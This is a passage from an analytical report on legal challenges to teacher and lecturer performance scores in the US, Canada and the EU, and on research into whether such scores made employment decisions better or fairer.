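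Chance can explain the fall in her score better than he allowed. If scores in consecutive years correlate at 0.35, a teacher who scores exactly average one year has about a 6 percent chance of being in the bottom 7 percent the next. Many New York teachers must therefore have had a fall like Lederman's every year. Her score was back in the "effective" range for 2014–15. This strengthens the case against one-year scores, because such swings are normal for them.

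The ruling helped hardly anyone but Lederman, since McDonough cancelled only her score for one year. He declined to rule on the growth model because New York had by then suspended job consequences for the scores until 2019, promised a new model and created an appeal procedure. He also refused to unseal the confidential data Lederman requested. She had submitted written testimony from seven specialists, including Rothstein and professors from Stanford and Columbia, which few teachers could arrange.

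### The Ryerson arbitration

University lecturers in Canada got an arbitrator with power over their employer to decide whether a score measures teaching, which American teachers had failed to do. Ryerson University in Toronto, now Toronto Metropolitan University, had been discussing student evaluations of teaching with its faculty association since 2003. A formal grievance followed in 2009, according to Farr (2018), in *Arbitration decision on student evaluations of teaching applauded by faculty*.

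The arbitrator, William Kaplan, issued his award on 28 June 2018. *Student Opinion Surveys* (2019), by the New Brunswick faculty union AUNBT, notes that the case was an interest arbitration. In such cases, the arbitrator decides what a collective agreement should say when the two sides cannot agree. Kaplan could therefore consider what rule would be fair, while the American judges could consider only whether the existing rule was completely unreasonable.

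Both sides agreed that good teaching should be essential for promotion and that students' answers give useful information about their experience. They disagreed over whether the ratings measure how well someone teaches. Kaplan heard expert evidence on the ratings' weaknesses and found them "imperfect at best and biased and unreliable at worst" for that purpose, as quoted in *Should student evaluations be used in tenure and promotion?* (2018) by Goldblatt Partners, the faculty side's lawyers.

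The collective agreement supports the lawyers' account of the result. Toronto Metropolitan University's *MOU–24 Faculty Course Survey* records that Kaplan directed that survey results not be used to measure teaching effectiveness for promotion or tenure. The university also had to remove one question and replace the numbers on the answer scale with letters, so a committee has no average to compare with the department's.

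Ian Sakinofsky, a professor at Ryerson, explains in a talk on the award, *Limiting Use of Student Evaluations in Contracts*, that the university may still use the ratings as information about students' experience. A committee that reads that forty students were unhappy may well draw conclusions about the teaching. The university said in September 2018 that it would apply the changes from that autumn (Toronto Metropolitan University, 2018).

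The award binds only one university and one faculty association, but it has had a wider influence as an example because other unions can bring the same evidence to their own negotiations. It does not help lecturers who have no union or who are on temporary contracts that the agreement doesn't cover.

### Houston after 2023

Houston's arguments over teacher ratings continued after the 2017 settlement. In June 2023 the state replaced the district's superintendent with Mike Miles and its elected board with a board of managers. In August, Miles announced a new evaluation system that would eventually help decide teachers' pay and jobs. The union sued on 30 August, and a county judge (Fredericka Phillips, according to the television station KVIA) blocked the system the next day.

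This time the union challenged how the district had adopted the system, arguing that it had not consulted teachers as Texas law required. A week later the board adopted the state's standard evaluation system, according to Community Impact's *Houston ISD adopts state-approved teacher evaluation system in response to lawsuit* (2023). Miles explained that the district needed some way to evaluate teachers after the court blocked its own system. The teachers' procedural challenge had stopped a rating system within days, while the 2014 challenge to the formula itself had taken three years to produce a partial ruling.

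The delay lasted two school years. For 2025–26 the district introduced its Teacher Excellence System, which covers about 11,000 teachers. Quality of instruction, which administrators judge in monthly "spot observations", counts for 45 percent, and pupils' achievement counts for 35 percent, according to Defender Network's *Houston ISD teachers TES system*. Houston Landing's *HISD board approves new teacher evaluation system ahead of pay-for-performance plan* reports that the plan was to pay teachers at about half of Houston's schools between $62,000 and $92,000 depending on their rating. One teacher told the board that the system penalises teachers whose pupils are high-achieving or still learning English, the same groups that came up in the lawsuit over value-added scores.

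The union went back to court in July 2025 over teacher raises. A new state law funded raises of $2,500 for teachers with three or four years' experience and $5,000 for those with more, but Houston wanted to award raises by performance. A judge denied the union's request for a restraining order without giving her reasons in court, according to *Judge denies restraining order for local union after lawsuit against HISD* (Willis, 2025).

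Texas AFT's *Houston Federation of Teachers Secures Court Victory in Pay-for-Performance Dispute* reports that Judge Cheryl Elliott Thornton later issued an injunction barring the district from putting the state's money into its merit-pay plan, though she did not order it to pay by seniority. The union argued that only districts with a state-approved evaluation system may depart from the seniority raises, and that Houston's lacked approval. News reports back up the lawsuit and the July refusal, but the account of the injunction comes only from the side that won it, so its exact terms are uncertain.

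Houston still plans to pay teachers by results after the court case. In *HISD’s new pay-for-performance model explained*, the district promises raises of up to $6,000 a year from 2026–27 and larger ones tied to effectiveness ratings from 2028–29. The district says it compares teachers with peers in similar jobs and does not require a fixed score. This protects a teacher from an unusually hard test or a strict rubric. But a teacher who improves only as much as her peers will be rated no higher, which is close to what McDonough objected to in New York.

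Observation ratings can be as hard to check as a secret formula. A Houston mathematics teacher with 26 years' experience sued in September 2026, alleging that the district had dismissed her for reporting testing irregularities and racial discrimination. Romero (2026), in *Teacher alleges Houston ISD fired her for reporting testing irregularities*, describes her claim that her spot-observation scores were lowered on purpose. According to the complaint, a colleague heard an assistant principal say the principal "makes her change SPOT scores". The teacher also says the official who heard her grievance was receiving copies of the evidence being gathered against her.

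No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, publishing the formula would not have helped her, because the calculation was correct but used false marks. She needed a record of each original mark, with the date and the observer's name, and a second observer who did not report to the same principal.

### European data-protection law

Under Article 22 of the European General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Losing a job or a promotion would normally count as such an effect.

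An employer can use such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a doubtful basis at work, because an employee may fear the consequences of refusing. Where the employer relies on consent or a contract, the employee can still demand that a human step in, and she can give her own view and contest the result.

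Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but having somebody sign the decision, as most schools and universities do, may not be enough to avoid it. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a university that nearly always follows a supplier's score could not avoid Article 22 by having a committee sign the decision. Extending the ruling from loans to promotions is an inference, but the argument applies easily to both. Italy's thresholds for professors are a harder case, because a committee also judged each candidate's work and public rules set out the formula.

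A person subject to such a decision is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result.

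Sending her the formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the outcome. Such an explanation might have been very useful in Houston. Suppose a teacher's 25 pupils fall short of their predicted results by 0.21 on average, and the standard error is 0.10. Her ratio is −2.1, which would have put her in Houston's lowest band. Now suppose one of those pupils, who fell short by 1.00, was not really in her class. Removing him changes her average to −0.18 and her ratio to −1.7, which moves her up a band. She could find that error herself if she could see each pupil's predicted and actual results.

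The court dealt with trade secrets differently from Smith. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which matters for teachers because their scores come from their pupils' test results. National law may not give trade secrets automatic priority.

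The rights that the GDPR gives a lecturer do not make her score valid. She can have errors in her data corrected, such as an article missing from her profile. If her h-index is correct but a poor guide to her research, she has a right to an explanation and perhaps to human review, though the regulation does not forbid the committee from using it.

### The AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A system that rated a teacher's enthusiasm from her face or voice would almost certainly break this rule. The European Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, so software that labels students' written comments as positive or negative falls outside it. A model that rates the warmth of a lesson from a typed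 transcript probably does too.

Most systems for scoring staff would instead be "high-risk" under the Act, a category that includes AI systems intended to evaluate workers' performance and behaviour or to make decisions on promotion or dismissal. Their developers will have to control the quality of the data, document how the system works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using one at work. A person seriously harmed by a decision can ask her employer for a clear explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

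The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category. Until then, a European lecturer rated by a language model depends mainly on the GDPR and her own country's employment law.

The Act also covers fewer of the scores in use than its wording on employment suggests, because it applies to systems that infer how to produce their output, not to those that only carry out rules written by people. It clearly covers a language-model rater but not an h-index threshold, which can end a career just as quickly. Lawyers could argue either way about a value-added model, since people choose the equation but the computer estimates the weights from data.

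### Italy's algorithm for assigning teachers

Italian judges had already dealt with an algorithm that assigned teachers to posts. The education ministry used it after a 2015 school reform to place teachers across the country, based on their ranking and preferences. It sent some to distant provinces, or to a level of school they had not asked for, although posts they had preferred were available. The ministry could not give them a reason beyond the software's output.

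The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of these teachers in April 2019. It considered software well suited to large, routine tasks, but treated the algorithm as an administrative rule like any other. Teachers and judges had to be able to find out who had written it, how it produced decisions, what priorities it applied and which data it used, all explained in ordinary language rather than code.

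In December 2019 the same court set three conditions for decisions by algorithm. People must be able to know that the algorithm exists and understand how it works, a human must be able to check and overrule its decision, and the algorithm must not discriminate. The judges dismissed commercial secrecy as an objection because, in their view, a company that supplies such a tool to the state accepts the transparency that comes with public power.

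In practice this is close to the Houston ruling, since in both places a public employer has to disclose the formula or stop using it. But the Italian teachers could spot an error more easily. The published rules determine the right assignment, so a teacher who sees a lower-ranked colleague in the post she asked for knows that something has gone wrong. A teacher with a value-added score of −0.21 has nothing similar to compare it with.

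### What each route gives the person scored

| Route | Reasons | Data and method | Correction | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-procedure claim (Houston) | Enough detail to show an error | Enough to check the score, or the employer can't dismiss on it | None ordered | A hearing, which Texas law already required |
| Rational-basis claim (Florida, Tennessee) | None | None | None | None |
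| State-law review (Lederman) | The state has to defend the score in court | Request to unseal data refused | Score cancelled, not recalculated | None ordered |
| Arbitration (Ryerson) | None | None | Ratings no longer count as a measure of teaching | A committee judges teaching by other evidence |
| GDPR | How the person's data led to the result | Her own data; a court or regulator weighs trade secrets | Wrong data corrected | Usually, if the decision was automated |
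| AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Documentation, mainly for regulators | None for a single score | Human oversight |
| Italian administrative law | A full explanation in ordinary language | The rule behind the code | A court can cancel the decision | A person must be able to overrule it |

Only the Ryerson award and the Lederman ruling dealt with whether a score should count, and Lederman did so for just one score in one year. The other routes mostly protect a teacher against calculation errors or against having no person to appeal to. These protections matter, as the 44 wrong ratings in the District of Columbia show. But they can all miss lasting bias that comes from the pupils a teacher is given or from prejudice that observers share.

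Human review is the weakest remedy when the reviewer has no evidence other than the score. A principal who receives a score of −2.1 and a form on which to agree or disagree will probably agree, particularly if the district also judges her by how many low scorers she removes. Smith found it hard to believe that a hearing officer in Houston would feel free to disregard the score that the board itself used to define an ineffective teacher.

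The cheapest useful remedy would be to show every teacher the predicted and actual result of each pupil who counted towards her score, and to correct any mistakes she finds without recalculating other teachers' scores. She could check the results privately, before any hearing, and without a lawyer or the supplier's code. Houston gave its teachers the list of pupils but not the figures they needed to use it.

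## Have scores made employment decisions better or fairer?

Across the United States, scoring teachers did not measurably change how much pupils learned. In a few places, especially the District of Columbia, it led weak teachers to leave or improve. The evidence on fairness is thinner. Black teachers and men received low ratings more often than white teachers and women, mostly because of the part of the rating that principals gave. Nobody has established whether the old system, which dismissed hardly anyone, treated Black teachers and men better.

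### The national result

Between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and the District of Columbia introduced new evaluation systems, but they didn't all start at once. Thirteen states began in 2014 alone, and six never did. Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, a working paper that a journal published in 2025, used these different starting dates to estimate what the reforms achieved. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

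effect = change in results where the reform began − change over the same years where it did not

If results rose by 0.02 standard deviations in both the reforming states and the comparison states, the estimated effect of the reforms is zero.

The researchers used test results for third to eighth grade from nearly every American school district. The average effect was close to zero, and they could rule out gains larger than 0.015 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.009 in English. A gain of 0.015 would move a pupil at the 50th percentile up by less than one percentile. They also ruled out increases of more than about one percentage point in high-school graduation and college enrolment. Results were similar on a national test that carries no consequences for schools, so drilling for state tests had not skewed the findings.

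The reforms were expensive and had no visible benefit. Bleiberg and colleagues put the cost of teacher evaluation at roughly $2 billion a year, and the new systems could take 19 days of administrators' time in a school year. Fewer teachers felt satisfied or secure in their jobs.

Bleiberg and colleagues offer five explanations. Teachers' unions and some state politicians opposed the reforms, and some states changed their laws to win federal money but did little else. The American school system is decentralised, so the federal government could pay for new rules but had little control over how districts and principals applied them. Principals lacked the time and expertise to give useful feedback, especially in subjects they had never taught. The early successes came from unusual cities, some of which had mayors in charge of the schools and plenty of people wanting to teach. Teachers had to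 accept more risk without more pay, which made the job less attractive.

Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from other research, and the national data can't show how much each factor mattered. The data do cast doubt on a sixth explanation, that states designed their systems badly. The researchers counted how many of ten recommended features each state required, such as several observations a year or bonuses for high ratings. States that required seven or more did no better than the rest. That comparison is less precise, though, and a gain of up to about 0.04 in the stricter states would still fit the data.

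### Why the predicted gains did not appear

Reformers had reason to expect more, because several simulations had shown that dismissing teachers with low value-added scores would raise achievement (Bleiberg and colleagues cite three).

| Simulated policy | Predicted gain in pupils' results, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the lowest-scoring 20% of second-year teachers | 0.018 |
| Dismiss the lowest-scoring 25% of first- and second-year teachers | 0.025 |
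| Dismiss 40% of first-year teachers | 0.045 |

Districts did nothing of the kind. Nationally, principals rated fewer than 1 percent of teachers unsatisfactory, and formal dismissals for poor performance remained rare.

Dismissing so few teachers can improve results only slightly. In the earlier example, true teacher effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 and one year's score has a reliability of 0.69, so the true effects of the lowest-scoring 1 percent of teachers are about 0.33 below average. Replacing them with average teachers raises the district's results by 1 percent of 0.33, or about 0.003. Doing this every year for five years would add less than 0.02, even if every replacement were average from the first day, which is unlikely because most are beginners.

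The national result therefore shows that the reforms, as districts ran them, did very little. It is weaker evidence against the simulations. Bleiberg and colleagues say their estimates rule out the gains that models predict from dismissing 10 to 20 percent of new teachers, which they put at 0.01 to 0.02. But their upper limit in mathematics is 0.015, which rules out only the upper half of that range, and districts never dismissed that many new teachers.

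The simulations are also too optimistic because they assume that a district can always find replacements of average ability and that the risk of dismissal puts nobody off teaching. The national reforms reduced the supply of new teachers, although more of those who did train had attended selective colleges. In Houston, where the district used value-added scores in dismissals, Julie Cullen, Cory Koedel and Eric Parsons found that the least effective teachers became more likely to leave and the most effective less likely. The change was too small to affect pupils' results meaningfully.

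### The threat of dismissal in the District of Columbia

The District of Columbia dismissed many teachers under its IMPACT system, which scores each teacher from 100 to 400. In the first three years, the district immediately dismissed teachers who scored below 175. Those who scored between 175 and 249 were rated "minimally effective" and had one year to improve. Teachers who scored 250 or higher did not risk dismissal over their scores. On average, 3.8 percent of teachers a year lost their jobs under these rules.

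A teacher who scores 249 is probably no worse than one who scores 250, but only the first faces dismissal. Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, used this accident to measure what the threat does. Their method, a regression discontinuity, fits a trend on each side of the cut-off and measures the jump between them:

next year's outcome = trend in this year's score + α × (1 if this year's score is below 250, otherwise 0)

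The jump, α, is the effect of the threat. In the first year it was too small to detect, perhaps because few teachers believed the threat. In the summer of 2011 the district dismissed its first group of teachers with two "minimally effective" ratings in a row. After that, the threat raised the share who left voluntarily by 11 percentage points, from about 20 percent. Those who stayed scored 12.6 points (0.27 of a standard deviation) higher the next year than they otherwise would have.

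Dee and Wyckoff found a similar improvement, 10.9 points, among teachers who had scored just above 350 and could earn a permanent pay rise by doing so again. This result is less certain, because the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they used only the teachers closest to the cut-off.

These gains are in teachers' ratings, not in pupils' learning, and fewer than a fifth of the teachers had value-added scores. Some of the improvement may also reflect which teachers stayed, if those who expected to do better the next year were more willing to risk staying. Reviewers at the US education department's What Works Clearinghouse (2014) concluded that the paper did not meet their standards, because it lacked the information needed to check whether the teachers on either side of the cut-off were comparable.

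A second study, *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff, 2019), strengthens the main finding. It examined the system after the district had redesigned it and raised its standards. Teachers under immediate threat of dismissal were again about 11 percentage points less likely to return, an increase in departures of roughly 40 percent according to the University of Virginia's *Study*. The evidence that those who stayed improved came with more caveats this time. Principals don't seem to have inflated threatened teachers' scores to protect them, since visiting evaluators, who did not know the teachers' earlier ratings, gave similar scores.

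Pupils in Washington, D.C., benefited when low-rated teachers left. *A Lasting Impact* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2017) reports that the district replaced most of its very weak teachers with people whose pupils did better, especially in mathematics. The underlying study, by Melinda Adnot and colleagues, estimated gains in the affected grades of 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading. These large gains went mostly to poor children, because 90 percent of the turnover among low-performing teachers was in high-poverty schools (*D.C.'s high-stakes teacher evaluations raise teacher quality, student achievement*, Education Next, 2017).

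Few other districts could count on the same result. Wyckoff told Education Week (2019) that the District of Columbia has a pool of fairly good applicants, which "probably doesn't exist everywhere". Where the replacement is no better than the teacher who left, pupils go through the disruption without getting better teaching. Even in the District of Columbia, schools that lost a top-rated teacher usually got a worse one, and reading results fell.

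### Tennessee and the Gates programme

Before Tennessee's new evaluation system began in 2011, the state's districts were about 0.10 standard deviations behind similar districts elsewhere. Within two years they had caught up. Guthrie, Hernández and Grissom (2021), in *What We Have Learned from a Decade of Research*, conclude that evaluation probably played an important role, but note that Tennessee also changed its tenure rules, raised its academic standards and spent a lot of federal money at about the same time. Comparing Tennessee only with states that also raised their standards gave similar results, but this does not account for the tenure changes or the federal money.

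Tennessee improved, but it is hard to say that teachers' scores were the reason. The departure of weak teachers does not easily explain the improvement. The state had caught up by 2013, but among mathematics teachers, the lowest-performing fifth began leaving at significantly higher rates than the best fifth only in 2014. Better feedback could have worked faster. Teachers did improve more quickly in schools with frequent observations and several evaluators, but those schools may also be well run in other ways. When state rules required extra observations for some low-rated teachers, those teachers improved no more than colleagues who had narrowly avoided the requirement.

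Tennessee teachers have come to accept the system. In the state's 2025 survey, 86 percent said the evaluation process was fair to them, up from about half in 2012, according to the Tennessee Department of Education. Generous ratings probably help, since more than three quarters of the state's teachers now get one of the top two. Guthrie and colleagues describe a study in which teachers who had narrowly reached a higher rating were more satisfied with their jobs than those who had narrowly missed it.

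The Gates Foundation's Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching was a more deliberate test of the same ideas. It put $575 million into better evaluation in three large school districts and four charter-school organisations, which used the results to decide on hiring, pay and dismissal. In 2018 the research organisation RAND reported that test results and graduation rates were largely unchanged after five years. The programme had also failed in one of its main aims, to give poor and minority pupils better access to effective teachers. Dee, James and Wyckoff rightly note that RAND also found the implementation incomplete, but if sites with this much money and outside help couldn't carry out the plan, an ordinary district is unlikely to.

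Bonuses on their own have also achieved little. In Nashville, researchers randomly chose which mathematics teachers could earn up to $15,000 if their pupils did well enough, and found no effect on results. Trials in New York and Texas with smaller rewards found none either. *Incentives, Expectancy, and Social Identity* (Blazar, Adnot and Zhong, 2022) cites a later review of many such schemes, which found an average gain of 0.04 standard deviations.

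Feedback without any serious threat has sometimes done better. In Cincinnati, experienced teachers from other schools evaluated mid-career teachers over several visits in a year, and those teachers got better at raising mathematics results, but not English results. Chicago's trial of a new observation system improved reading in the first group of schools but had no effect in the second, where the district provided much less training and support.

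Bleiberg and colleagues did find gains when they looked separately at two states and four districts that NCTQ had named as models, including Tennessee and the District of Columbia. The gains averaged 0.09 in mathematics and 0.07 in English. But NCTQ chose these places partly because their results had improved, so the comparison can't show that evaluation caused the gains.

### Scores compared with principals' judgement

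In schools that don't use scores, the principal usually decides which teachers to keep. To test principals' judgment, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2008) asked principals in a school district in the western United States to rate their teachers in confidence, then compared the ratings with the teachers' value-added scores. The correlation was about 0.3, even after they allowed for noise in the scores. Principals could usually identify the best and worst teachers but could not tell those in the middle apart.

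In one study, principals' ratings predicted pupils' future gains better than a teacher's experience, degrees or salary did, and past value-added scores predicted those gains better than the ratings. An early version of the study also found that principals rated men and teachers without tenure lower than their pupils' results justified. But the principals' ratings predicted which teachers parents would ask for better than the scores did, so principals were probably noticing qualities that tests miss.

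From 2004, principals in Chicago could dismiss teachers on probation without documenting a reason or holding a hearing. Jacob (2011) found that they more often dismissed teachers who were frequently absent or had low value-added scores, as one would hope. But their choices also varied with the teachers' demographic characteristics, so decisions that took performance into account could still be prejudiced.

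In practice the choice is seldom between a principal and a formula, since most districts combine them. Jonah Rockoff and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment on this in New York City, where a random selection of principals received their teachers' value-added scores. Those principals revised their opinions, and did so more when the score was precise or when they had been unsure about the teacher. In outline, a sensible principal would reason like this:

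revised opinion = w × score + (1 − w) × earlier opinion

w = u² / (u² + s²)

In this formula, u is her uncertainty about the teacher and s is the standard error of the score. Suppose she thinks a teacher is average, with an uncertainty of 0.10, and then learns that the teacher's pupils scored 0.20 below their predictions. If the score comes from 25 pupils, its standard error is also 0.10 and w is 0.5, so she should lower her estimate to −0.10. If it comes from 75 pupils, w is about 0.75 and her estimate should be −0.15.

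In the experiment, low-scoring teachers became more likely to leave the schools that received the scores, and pupils' results in those schools rose slightly. The scores carried no automatic consequences, so a principal who knew that a teacher had been ill or had an unusually hard class could take that into account. The experiment measured how accurately principals judged teachers, but did not show whether principals became fairer to men or to Black teachers.

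New York later applied the same approach to tenure. The city gave principals more information about each candidate, including value-added scores where they existed, and made them justify their recommendations. Susanna Loeb, Luke Miller and James Wyckoff (2015) found that the share of candidates who received tenure fell from 94 percent to 56 percent. The city extended probation for most of the others and rejected few outright. Teachers with an extension were more likely to leave and be replaced by someone whom principals rated more highly. An extension is a sensible use of an unreliable score because it gives a teacher who has had one bad year another chance to show it was bad luck.

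### Who received the low ratings

Michigan has the most complete record of how a statewide system affected different groups. From 2011 the state required districts to rate every teacher using classroom observations and, for most teachers, a measure of pupils' growth. *Race and Gender Differences in Teacher Evaluation Ratings and Teacher Employment Outcomes* (Drake, Cowen and Auletto, 2019) analysed the ratings of more than 97,000 teachers over five years. A low rating here means either of the bottom two of the four possible ratings.

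| | Black teachers | White teachers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rating in a given year, whole state | 7.5% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Low rating in a given year, allowing for differences between schools | 3.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| At least one low rating in five years | 18.9% | 6.5% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

Most of the racial gap disappears when Black and white teachers in the same school are compared. Black teachers more often work in schools that give many low ratings, such as charter schools, where low ratings were about five times as common as in traditional public schools. Those schools may have weaker teachers or harsher evaluators, but the figures can't show which. The gender gap is as wide within schools as it is overall.

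The gap that remains within schools depends on the racial makeup of the staff. The yearly rate of low ratings was 4.6 percent for Black teachers with few Black colleagues but 2.1 percent where most of the staff were Black. Pupils' test results don't explain this. Chalkbeat's *Study suggests ‘deck might be stacked’ against African-American teachers in Michigan* (2019) reports that researchers found no racial or gender difference in how much teachers helped pupils advance on state exams. So Michigan's overall ratings, in which administrators' observations usually weighed most, differed between groups even though the calculated part did not.

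Teachers often lose their place after a low rating. In traditional public schools, about 41 percent of those rated "ineffective" left their school within a year, compared with 6 or 7 percent of those rated "effective". Black teachers with low ratings were, if anything, slightly more likely to stay than other teachers with low ratings, so the inequality arose when administrators assigned the ratings, not afterwards. Education Week reports that schools formally dismissed few of these teachers and more often counselled them to leave. A count of dismissals would miss most of these departures, and teachers who leave this way do not get a hearing.

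Michigan lost about 27 percent of its Black teachers between 2011 and 2015, but causes other than the ratings must explain most of that decline. Even if low ratings raised departures as much as the comparison suggests, the difference in ratings would account for about one extra departure a year per 100 Black teachers.

Blazar, Adnot and Zhong found that Black teachers in the District of Columbia were 3 percentage points more likely than white teachers to face a threat of dismissal over the first seven years of IMPACT, and 5 points less likely to qualify for a permanent pay rise. Black teachers who did qualify were 15 points less likely than their white counterparts to accept the rise, because accepting meant giving up some job protection. After the district restricted the rises to high-poverty schools, the gap in acceptance shrank to as little as 3 points. The rule change may not have caused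 this, but the gap suggests that a reward can be unequal even among people with identical ratings.

These figures cover only the new systems. Before the reforms, evaluators rated almost everyone satisfactory, which left little room for unequal ratings, though unequal treatment could still occur informally. A system that produces more low ratings creates more opportunities for prejudice to have an effect, even if each rating is more accurate than before.

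### Predicting who will teach well

Aaron Chalfin and colleagues (2016) trained a machine-learning model on data from the Measures of Effective Teaching project to predict which teachers' pupils would make the least progress. They estimated that denying tenure to the tenth of teachers ranked lowest by the model, rather than the tenth rated lowest by principals, would raise pupils' average results by 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations. Like the earlier simulations, this estimate assumes that average teachers are available as replacements and that nobody changes their behaviour once schools use the model to decide tenure.

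Better hiring is more attractive than dismissal, since nobody has to lose a job. Jacob, Rockoff and colleagues (2018) followed applicants for teaching jobs in the District of Columbia's schools, who had taken written tests, been interviewed and taught sample lessons. University grades and performance in the sample lesson strongly predicted new teachers' later ratings. Yet these measures, which the district had already collected, had little or no bearing on which applicants principals hired.

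Sima Sajjadiani and colleagues (2019) applied machine learning to the application forms of 16,071 would-be teachers, including their descriptions of earlier jobs and reasons for leaving. Applicants who had left for better jobs tended to do well as teachers, while those who had left to escape bad ones tended to do worse. The researchers calculated that their model could improve selection and reduce the risk of disadvantaging minority applicants.

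All such models face what computer scientists call the selective labels problem. A district learns how well someone teaches only if it hires her. Suppose 100 applicants have poor university grades, and principals hire the ten who gave brilliant sample lessons. Those ten turn out to be good teachers, so a model trained on the district's staff may give poor grades no weight. It has no data on the 90 applicants the principals rejected. If the district then relies on the model and stops watching sample lessons, it will hire people quite unlike those the model was trained on.

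Tenure decisions have the same problem, because nobody sees how a teacher who was denied tenure would have developed. This missing information also affects fairness. If principals hire Black applicants only when they are outstanding, the records will contain few ordinary Black teachers, and a model will have little data for assessing one.

Dan Goldhaber, Cyrus Grout and Nick Huntington-Klein (2017) used scoring errors in Spokane, Washington, to account for applicants who were never hired. School staff there scored applicants on a form and sometimes added up the points wrongly, which moved some people up or down the list for reasons unrelated to their ability. Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher went on to raise their pupils' results by an extra 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations and were 2.5 percentage points less likely to leave. The form was an ordinary checklist that people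 filled in, so a district may not need machine learning to hire better.

The outcome a hiring model predicts matters as much as its accuracy. If a district trains a model on its composite ratings, the model will give higher scores to applicants whom observers are likely to rate highly, so any bias in those ratings will affect applicants before they have taught a lesson.

### How schools and teachers respond

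People change their behaviour when a score affects their jobs. Italian academics cited themselves more, and teachers have concentrated on whatever their rating measures. In a Kenyan experiment, Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer (2010) offered teachers prizes for their pupils' exam results. Pupils' scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but the gains did not last. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions.

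Observation ratings can narrow teaching too, because teachers at risk of dismissal have good reason to concentrate on the easier skills, which may not be the ones pupils most need. In the District of Columbia, teachers under threat of dismissal improved by about 0.3 standard deviations on easier parts of the rubric, such as making good use of lesson time, but by only about 0.15 on harder ones, such as developing pupils' deeper understanding. Blazar and colleagues found this pattern mainly among Black teachers, and suggest that people who have had less success under a system concentrate on what they are most confident they can achieve.

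Outright cheating is rarer. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) looked for suspicious answer patterns in Chicago and estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms a year, and found more of it when the stakes rose. In Atlanta, state investigators found cheating at 44 schools in 2011. Most proven cases involve targets for schools or pupils, not scores for individual teachers. In the first years of IMPACT, independent test-security firms found serious violations in at most a dozen District of Columbia classrooms a year.

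Cheating is also unfair to the next teacher. Suppose a fourth-grade teacher inflates her class's results by 0.20, and the value-added model gives last year's score a weight of 0.8. The model will then predict fifth-grade scores for those pupils that are 0.16 too high. If their new teacher is exactly average and has a class of 25, her ratio will be about −1.6, which Houston would have labelled "below".

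Principals can improve a school's results by changing which grades teachers are assigned to. Jason Grissom, Demetra Kalogrides and Susanna Loeb (2017) found that elementary schools in a large urban district tended to assign their more effective teachers to the grades that took state tests and move less effective ones to the youngest classes. Pupils in those early classes learned less, and they were still behind when they took their first state test in third grade. Weak teachers moved to these untested grades also receive no value-added score. The evidence that teachers themselves avoid difficult classes is weaker. Some have told interviewers that they do, and scoring gives them a clear incentive, but schools sorted pupils and teachers long before teachers were scored.

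Principals adjust ratings as well, usually upwards. Matthew Kraft and Allison Gilmour (2017) surveyed evaluators in an urban district and found that they considered more than three times as many teachers below standard as they rated that way. In interviews, principals cited the extra work a low rating creates and their doubts about finding anyone better. This leniency protects many teachers from an unreliable score. But a principal who thinks ten teachers are weak and gives only three of them a low rating is choosing which three, and the official record won't show that she thought the other seven were weak too. In Houston, however, teachers alleged that principals were pressured to lower observation ratings to match poor test scores.

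### When a score made decisions fairer

Scores have helped most when they gave decision-makers information independent of their own opinions. New York's principals learned from scores about teachers they knew little about. In the 1960s, the first citation database helped scientists in obscure departments, and members of minorities, whom hiring committees would otherwise have ignored. In both cases, the people scored had done their work before the scores mattered, and somebody could still overrule the scores.

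Scores have reproduced unfairness when they consisted largely of the judgements they were meant to keep in check. In Michigan, ratings turned administrators' opinions into a category with legal consequences. The opinions may have been no worse than before, but they became easier to act on and looked more objective. Using such ratings to train a hiring model would have the same effect on applicants.

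The racial gap in a composite teacher rating depends on how its components are weighted. Grissom and Bartanen found that white teachers' observation ratings in Tennessee are 0.15 standard deviations higher than Black teachers'. The two groups' value-added scores are about equal, and the correlation between the two measures is about 0.3. If both measures are on the same scale, a rating based only on observation has a gap of 0.15 standard deviations. Giving value-added scores a weight of 30 percent reduces the gap to about 0.125, and a weight of 50 percent reduces it to about 0.09.

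States that have dropped test results from their evaluations may therefore have widened the racial gap in teachers' ratings while protecting teachers from the errors in value-added scores. The change may hurt a Black teacher in a mostly white school, because her rating now depends more on her principal's opinion. It may help a teacher of any race who is given the hardest pupils every year, if the principal knows this.
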